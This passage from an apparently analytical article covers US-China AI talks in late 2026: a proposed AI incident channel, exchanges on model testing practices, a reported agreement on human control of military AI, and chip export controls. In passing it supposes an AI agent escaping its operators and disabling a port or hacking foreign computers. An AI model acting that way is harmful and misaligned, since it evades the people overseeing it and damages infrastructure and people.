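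Neither text mentions comparing models or counting chips. The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not say which incidents it would cover or what each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to stay narrow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought it would likely be used if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested accidents that cause serious harm, such as an unintended cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

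Such a channel could still prevent some false alarms. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and disabled an American port, a quick call from Beijing might stop Washington from treating it as an attack. The call would be more convincing if Beijing also sent technical records, because a government that had ordered the attack would also say it was an accident. But Washington would learn little from the channel about a Chinese model that had caused no incident.

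The November exchange was supposed to go a little further. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", in remarks carried by ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would at least make capability part of the discussion, but two governments can compare how they test models without revealing any results.

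UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the exchange for the 27th, apparently of November, and had been discussing its agenda and participants. On the 24th, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. It is unclear whether they met on the 27th. The announced plans covered risks, incidents and testing practices, but not disclosure of what either side's unreleased models could do.

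President Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no agreement on military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring from outside would be hard because a missile launch looks the same whether an officer or a program approved it.

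Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Controls like these slow a rival without bombing or hacking it, and they don't require US officials to know which Chinese developer is closest to a breakthrough. Anews says they have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. On 4 December China's foreign ministry complained of a "technological iron curtain".

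The controls may also make Chinese progress harder to follow. Alibaba is training its next main model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Singapore, the foreign provider has records that American officials might persuade it to share. If the company trains on Chinese chips in Inner Mongolia instead, the records stay in China, and outside analysts have to rely more on satellite pictures of the cooling fans.
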